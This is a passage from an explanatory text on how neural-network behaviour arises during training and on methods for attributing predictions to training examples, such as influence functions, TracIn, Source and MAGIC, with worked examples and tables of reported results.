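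Chen and colleagues did this kind of experiment in 2024 with a different mechanism. They had noticed that language models develop an internal representation of syntax quite suddenly, shortly before their grammar improves. They manipulated when the representation appeared and confirmed that it caused the improvement.

Researchers can also alter the training data. Qin and colleagues varied the complexity of the sentences in the data and found that this determined whether models learned grammatical rules or surface shortcuts. The changes to replay memory and reward in the game experiments are similar interventions, and they provide better evidence about causes than the curves from any one setup. Repeating a run with many seeds shows whether two changes always occur together. A single run in which one occurs without the other can refute a claim that one is necessary for the other. Even if the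 two always occur together, they may have a common cause.

Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that in-context learning can be limited to an early stage of training, and that models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it in their weights. A causal claim that is correct for an early checkpoint can therefore be misleading about the finished model.

### Should researchers study training instead?

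Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI must explain how training produces behaviour, but that most research examines finished models and patches their faults. Barez and colleagues describe the underlying problem similarly, saying that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Biderman and colleagues propose judging progress by three increasingly demanding abilities.

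The first is to predict a property of the model before training ends. Scaling laws already predict the loss from the model's size and the amount of computation. Predicting particular behaviours is harder. When researchers tried to forecast which passages a large model would memorise, its intermediate checkpoints gave better forecasts than fully trained smaller models, but the forecasts were still not good enough.

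The second is to intervene during training, for example by changing the mix of data when a bias starts to appear. The third is to design training so that it reliably produces a chosen result. Suppose developers want the share of women in an image generator's pictures of each profession to match official statistics. Using training pictures with those same proportions isn't enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that achieves this.

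They don't equate these abilities with understanding, since someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing why the curve works. But a theory that supports no predictions or interventions would hardly count as a theory.

The case for studying a network's training history is convincing when doing so corrects a mistake about the finished network. Some neurons activate for only one class of image, and researchers once thought they were a promising way to understand how networks work. Later experiments showed that these neurons harm performance, and Ranadive and colleagues found that they were left over from early training, the kind of vestigial structure Saphra warns about.

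The paper also responds to the objections that networks are too complicated for theory and that safety problems need fixes now. It argues that thermodynamics and genetics made progress on random processes by using statistics. It agrees that immediate safety fixes are often necessary, but argues that they tend to be brittle and that a science of training would supplement them.

This programme still needs post-hoc explanation, because every checkpoint study consists of such explanations, and an unfaithful method will give an unfaithful history. Many developers release only the final weights, or none. Pythia, with 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, is useful partly because such collections are uncommon. Causal experiments also need new training runs, which few groups can afford for the largest models, and a mechanism confirmed in a small model may not work the same way in a large one.

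The two approaches also suit different questions. Biderman and colleagues point out that a researcher who compares many seeds treats the peculiarities of each run as noise. But those peculiarities can matter to a hospital. If it has bought a network that relies on the tags in its X-rays, it needs to learn this by examining that network, even if 99 other runs of the same training procedure would have produced a sound network.

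## Can a prediction be traced to the training examples behind it?

A hospital that finds its network relies on X-ray tags may want to know which training images caused this. Attribution to input features can't identify them, because it keeps the network's weights fixed and scores only the parts of one image. Data attribution instead scores the training examples, usually by their effect on the network's loss for one test example, which here means any input whose prediction someone wants to explain.

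The most direct way to measure a training example's effect on a prediction is to delete the example, retrain the network and see how the test loss changes. If the loss rises, the example was helping. This is occlusion applied to the training set, but each query requires a full training run. The CIFAR-10 dataset has 50,000 training images, so scoring them all would take 50,000 runs. Researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients of the loss with respect to the weights.

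### Influence functions

Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep networks in 2017. The method changes an example's weight in the training loss by a tiny amount, rather than removing the example, and calculates how the network's optimal parameters would shift.

Let J(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and let θ* be the weights that minimise it. If example z gets an extra weight of ε, training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ), and the best weights shift by some amount Δ. The gradient is zero at the new minimum:

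∇J(θ* + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0

For a small shift, the first term is approximately HΔ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. The second term is approximately ε∇L(z, θ*). Solving for the shift gives

Δ ≈ -εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing one means setting ε to -1/n. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the test loss gives the influence formula:

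change in test loss after removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z_test, θ*) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

A training example thus has a large influence if it shifts the weights in a direction that matters for the test example. Directions in which the training loss is nearly flat contribute most, because the weights move furthest along them.

Suppose a model has one weight, its loss on a value y is (θ - y)²/2, and the training values are 1, 2 and 6. The best weight is their mean, 3. The gradient for the third value is 3 - 6 = -3 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing this value shifts the weight by -3/3 = -1, to 2. The true new weight is the mean of 1 and 2, or 1.5. In this model the formula always gives (n - 1)/n of the true shift, so the error would be negligible with 50,000 examples.

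Deep networks violate the assumptions behind the formula. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the formula requires one set of weights to be best and training to find it. A deep network can have many sets of weights with similar losses, and training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. The Hessian may then have negative eigenvalues, and if any eigenvalue is zero, it has no inverse. Researchers often add a small constant to its diagonal, which can make it invertible but also changes the scores. Size is another problem. ResNet-50 has 25.5 million weights, so its Hessian has about 650 trillion entries, and software has to approximate the calculation without building the matrix.

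### Does depth make influence estimates wrong?

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the actual effects of removing training examples. The first tests used the Iris dataset of 150 flowers and networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. For a network with one hidden layer of five neurons, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and increasing the depth to eight layers also lowered it considerably. The loss curved more sharply in deeper networks, which makes a linear approximation less accurate.

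They then tested larger networks on images. The table gives the rank correlation for the test image with the highest loss, calculated over the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence.

| Network | MNIST digits, weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
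| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the estimates get worse down the table on both datasets. Without it, LeNet has the lowest score on CIFAR-10 even though it is the smallest network tested there, and ResNet-18 has one of the highest. Each figure comes from a single test image. In the small convolutional network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the image, so differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance.

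For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But ImageNet has 1.2 million training images, and removing one may hardly change the network. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more epochs on all the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. Such changes can be much larger than the effect of removing an image, so the "true" effects were themselves unreliable.

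Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argue that the poor results for influence functions may come from flawed tests. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found that the network's depth and width had no significant effect on the quality of the estimates. They also criticise the use of rank correlation, which ignores the size of the effects. In one of their examples it was about 0.85 although the estimated and true values were far apart. Their other criticism is that researchers usually save time by continuing to train the finished network without the example instead of retraining from scratch. On MNIST this made the test loss fluctuate, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum.

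Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer and calculated influence only through that layer. With the other layers fixed, the usual classification loss is convex regardless of depth, so this experiment was unlikely to reveal harm from depth. Their estimates also became much worse in larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Influence estimates for single examples therefore agree poorly with retraining in large networks, but it is unclear how much of the error comes from the formula and how much from the retraining.

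More recent studies avoid the problem of tiny effects by removing many examples at once. They retrain on many random subsets of the data and compare the change in test loss with the sum of the removed examples' scores. The rank correlation between the two is the linear datamodeling score.

### TracIn: adding up effects during training

TracIn, from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020), avoids the Hessian by using the path the weights took during training. In its ideal form, it scores a training example by adding up the fall in test loss at every step that used that example. If each step uses one example, the scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in test loss. Integrated gradients has a similar property, but its path runs through inputs rather than weights.

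A training step on example z moves the weights by -η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate. The loss on test example z' therefore falls by approximately η∇L(z) · ∇L(z'). Developers rarely keep the weights from every step, so the practical version sums over checkpoints θ1, θ2 and so on:

TracIn(z, z') = Σ ηi × ∇L(z, θi) · ∇L(z', θi)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, and the product of the two gradients is 2.0 at an early checkpoint and -0.5 at the last one. TracIn gives 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.1 × (-0.5) = 0.15, so the example lowered the test loss overall. An investigator with only the finished model would get -0.05 and conclude that the example raised the test loss. The negative figure is correct that one more training step on this example would raise the test loss, but wrong about the example's overall effect during training.

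Pruthi and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did. Late in training the loss flattens and the gradients become small, so the last checkpoint contains less information about what the network learned. Different checkpoints also gave different information. In one CIFAR-10 run, the 30th checkpoint identified more mislabelled deer and frogs, while the 150th identified more mislabelled trucks.

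To test TracIn, Pruthi and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked all the images by their influence on their own loss. A mislabelled image tends to score highly because the network can learn its wrong label only from that image. The top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. This makes TracIn useful for cleaning data, but the test doesn't show that TracIn's scores predict the effect of retraining. Bae and colleagues note that the connection between the two is often unclear.

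The ideal version also assumes that training uses plain gradient descent with one example per step, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. The checkpoint version handles batches, but Barez and colleagues warn that it may be less accurate because it uses gradients from only a few points in training.

TracIn and removal scores can disagree even when both are computed exactly. If the training set contains two copies of an image, removing one may change nothing, so both copies get a removal score of about zero. Occlusion can similarly underrate features that can replace each other. TracIn gives credit to both copies, which Pruthi and colleagues consider an advantage, but a developer who wants to know whether deleting one copy would help needs the removal score.

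### Saving every weight update

Pfahler and Morik (2022), in *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process*, saved every weight update instead of a few checkpoints. Apart from the random starting values, a network's weights are the sum of all its updates. A layer's output before its nonlinear function is therefore also a sum, with one vector for each update. Pfahler and Morik scored each update by the dot product of its vector with the total. For example, if two updates contribute (2, 0) and (1, 4), the total is (3, 4), and the updates score 6 and 19.

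Unlike TracIn, this method can explain any layer, not just the final loss. Pfahler and Morik used it on a five-layer network for classifying graphs of interacting proteins and found that all but the last two of the layers they analysed responded in almost the same way to every class. They suspected that the network wasn't using its depth, and a version with only one graph layer was almost as accurate (71%, compared with 71.5%).

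The scores can be hard to interpret, though. For one late layer of a VGG-16 network, the most influential images came from a confusing mixture of classes, because the large updates at the start of training dominated the scores. The method also requires unusual batches that contain only one class, since otherwise an update mixes the effects of several classes. It doesn't cover the attention layers of transformers.

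Storage is the main obstacle. The VGG-16 network is 129 MB, but its 11,685 updates took up 1.5 terabytes. Saving them made training take about five and a half times as long, and each explanation took ten minutes.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

TracIn measures the immediate effect of each training step, but later steps can undo or preserve that effect. Unrolled differentiation accounts for this by treating the final parameters as a function of the weight given to each training example and applying the chain rule through every step.

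Suppose training uses one example at a time and step k uses example z. Without z, the weights after that step would differ by ηk∇L(z, θk). Each later step j multiplies this difference by (I - ηjHj), where Hj is the Hessian of the loss at that step and I is the identity matrix. The estimated change in the final weights from removing z is the sum of the differences that remain at the end of training, one for each step that used z.

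With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each later step multiplies the difference by 1 - 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so about 11% remains after ten steps. With a curvature of 0.01, each step multiplies it by 0.999, and 99% remains after ten steps. An example's effect therefore fades quickly in sharply curved directions and slowly in flat ones. This helps to explain why, as Biderman and colleagues note, data from later in training has a larger influence.

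*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that unrolling doesn't require training to have converged. But a straightforward implementation has to store the weights from every training step. In 2024, the largest use of exact unrolling that Bae and colleagues knew of was on a network with 300,000 parameters.

Bae and colleagues' method, Source, approximates unrolling by dividing training into a few segments and treating the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. Source is approximately an influence function when it uses one segment, but using several lets it separate stages of training, for example to score a document used to train a language model only before fine-tuning. Bae and colleagues tested Source on networks with up to 120 million parameters. They used six checkpoints, so it required about six times as much computation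 as influence functions with the same Hessian approximation. They report that Source predicted the effects of retraining better than existing methods, especially for networks that had not converged or had been trained in several stages.

#### Exact derivatives

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative exactly. It works backwards through the training run and recovers each earlier state as needed, so its memory use grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

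They removed random sets of 1% of the training examples and compared the predicted test losses with those of retrained networks. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. They fine-tuned Gemma with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so the result covers only the fine-tuning examples, not the much larger body of text the model first learned from.

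Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tested MAGIC again. For a 10-million-parameter ResNet-9, the correlation was 0.91 when they removed 1% of the training images and 0.78 when they removed 5%. The correlation falls because the derivative is exact only for very small changes in the data, and MAGIC extrapolates linearly from it to complete removal. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 short passages, the correlation was above 0.99 at both levels.

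MAGIC also requires the final network to respond smoothly to small changes in the weight given to each training example, and many standard training procedures don't meet this requirement. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often solve this problem by using the network from a few hundred steps into training as the starting point. But the scores then leave out whatever the network learned in those early steps.

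Explaining the prediction for one test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the network once, so explaining 500 would take as much as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by tracing weighted combinations of test examples and estimating the individual scores from the results. With 50 backward passes for 500 test examples, their best method reached a correlation of only 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on the language model. With 100 passes, it reached 0.45 and 0.55.

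### One training run or the average of many

A network's weights depend on its training data, the order of that data, and the random starting values. The effect of a training example can therefore mean two things. It can mean how this particular network would have differed if training had left out the example and kept everything else the same. It can also mean how the example changes the result on average, over many training runs with different starting values and data orders.

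Suppose removing an image raises the test loss by 0.3 in one training run and lowers it by 0.1 in another. The average effect is a rise of 0.1, which matches neither network and has the wrong sign for the second. A hospital tracing a prediction made by its own network needs the effect for that network, but a team choosing images for the next training run, which will use a new random order, needs the average.

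Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse these questions. Ilyas and Engstrom keep them separate and point out that perfect scores for single runs could be averaged to answer the second question, but the scores for one run can't be recovered from the average. They tested existing methods against a single run, although those methods are designed to predict the average effect, so part of the gap between 0.96 and 0.25 comes from the choice of question.

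### Which part of the training image mattered?

A list of influential images doesn't show what the network learned from them. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* combines data attribution with a saliency map. It scores a training image by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the test image's gradient:

S = cos(∇L(z_train), ∇L(z_test))

It then calculates the gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels. The resulting map shows where a small change to the training image would most alter its score for that test image. Using the cosine removes the effect of the gradients' lengths. The paper also tried influence functions but found them less satisfactory. It notes that they often select the same unusual or mislabelled images for many different test images.

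This approach can reveal a fault that isn't visible in the test image. In one experiment, researchers added a red square to the sheep images in a training set of sheep and cows. The network learned to use the square and often mistook sheep without it for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, since there was no square in the picture. The most influential training images contained sheep with the square, and their Grad-CAM maps highlighted the square.

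In another case, the network mistook a sheep for a dog. The two most harmful training images were one of a dalmatian and one of a dog and a sheep, in which the map highlighted the dog.

The researchers also tested the maps on CIFAR-10. They kept only the highest-scoring 20% of an image's pixels, trained the network on them for one step and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.078 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% made it rise by 0.083. Because the network had not previously trained on the images used in this test, the result shows that the maps find pixels that would influence a further step, not that those pixels shaped the network in the first place. A score that uses only the finished network can miss or reverse what happened earlier in training, as with the last checkpoint in the TracIn example.

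### The cost of tracing larger models

The table compares the methods. The scales are examples from the experiments above, not upper limits.

| Method | What developers must keep | Main computing cost | Scale of one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Final weights and training data | A gradient for every training example, plus an approximation of the inverse Hessian | ResNet-50, 25.5 million parameters |
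| TracIn | Several checkpoints and training data | A gradient for every training example at each checkpoint | ResNet-56, last layer only |
| Archived updates | Every weight update | Training takes about 5.5 times as long; 10 minutes per explanation | VGG-16, 129 MB |
| Source | About six checkpoints and training data | About six times that of influence functions | GPT-2, 120 million parameters |
| MAGIC | Everything needed to repeat the run exactly | Three to five training runs per test example | Gemma-2B, added LoRA weights only |

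Grosse and colleagues adapted influence functions to large language models in 2023, but the number of training examples remains a problem. *Influcoder* (2026) points out that these methods need a separate gradient for every training example and every query. It trains a small model to imitate the influence rankings, which reduces the computation needed to produce them, but the model can also reproduce their errors.

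The extra computation that gradient-based methods need doesn't always bring better results. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), BM25, a search formula that compares the words in two texts, does better than these methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it can't show that the model learned from a document, even when it finds the right one.

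*Under the Influence* (2026) tested whether influence functions can find text with a given property in a language model's original training data. The high-scoring texts were relevant on average, but some lacked the property. A high-scoring text without the property may have been scored wrongly, or it may have influenced the model indirectly. Retraining the model without that text and similar ones could help distinguish these cases, but influence functions are meant to avoid retraining.
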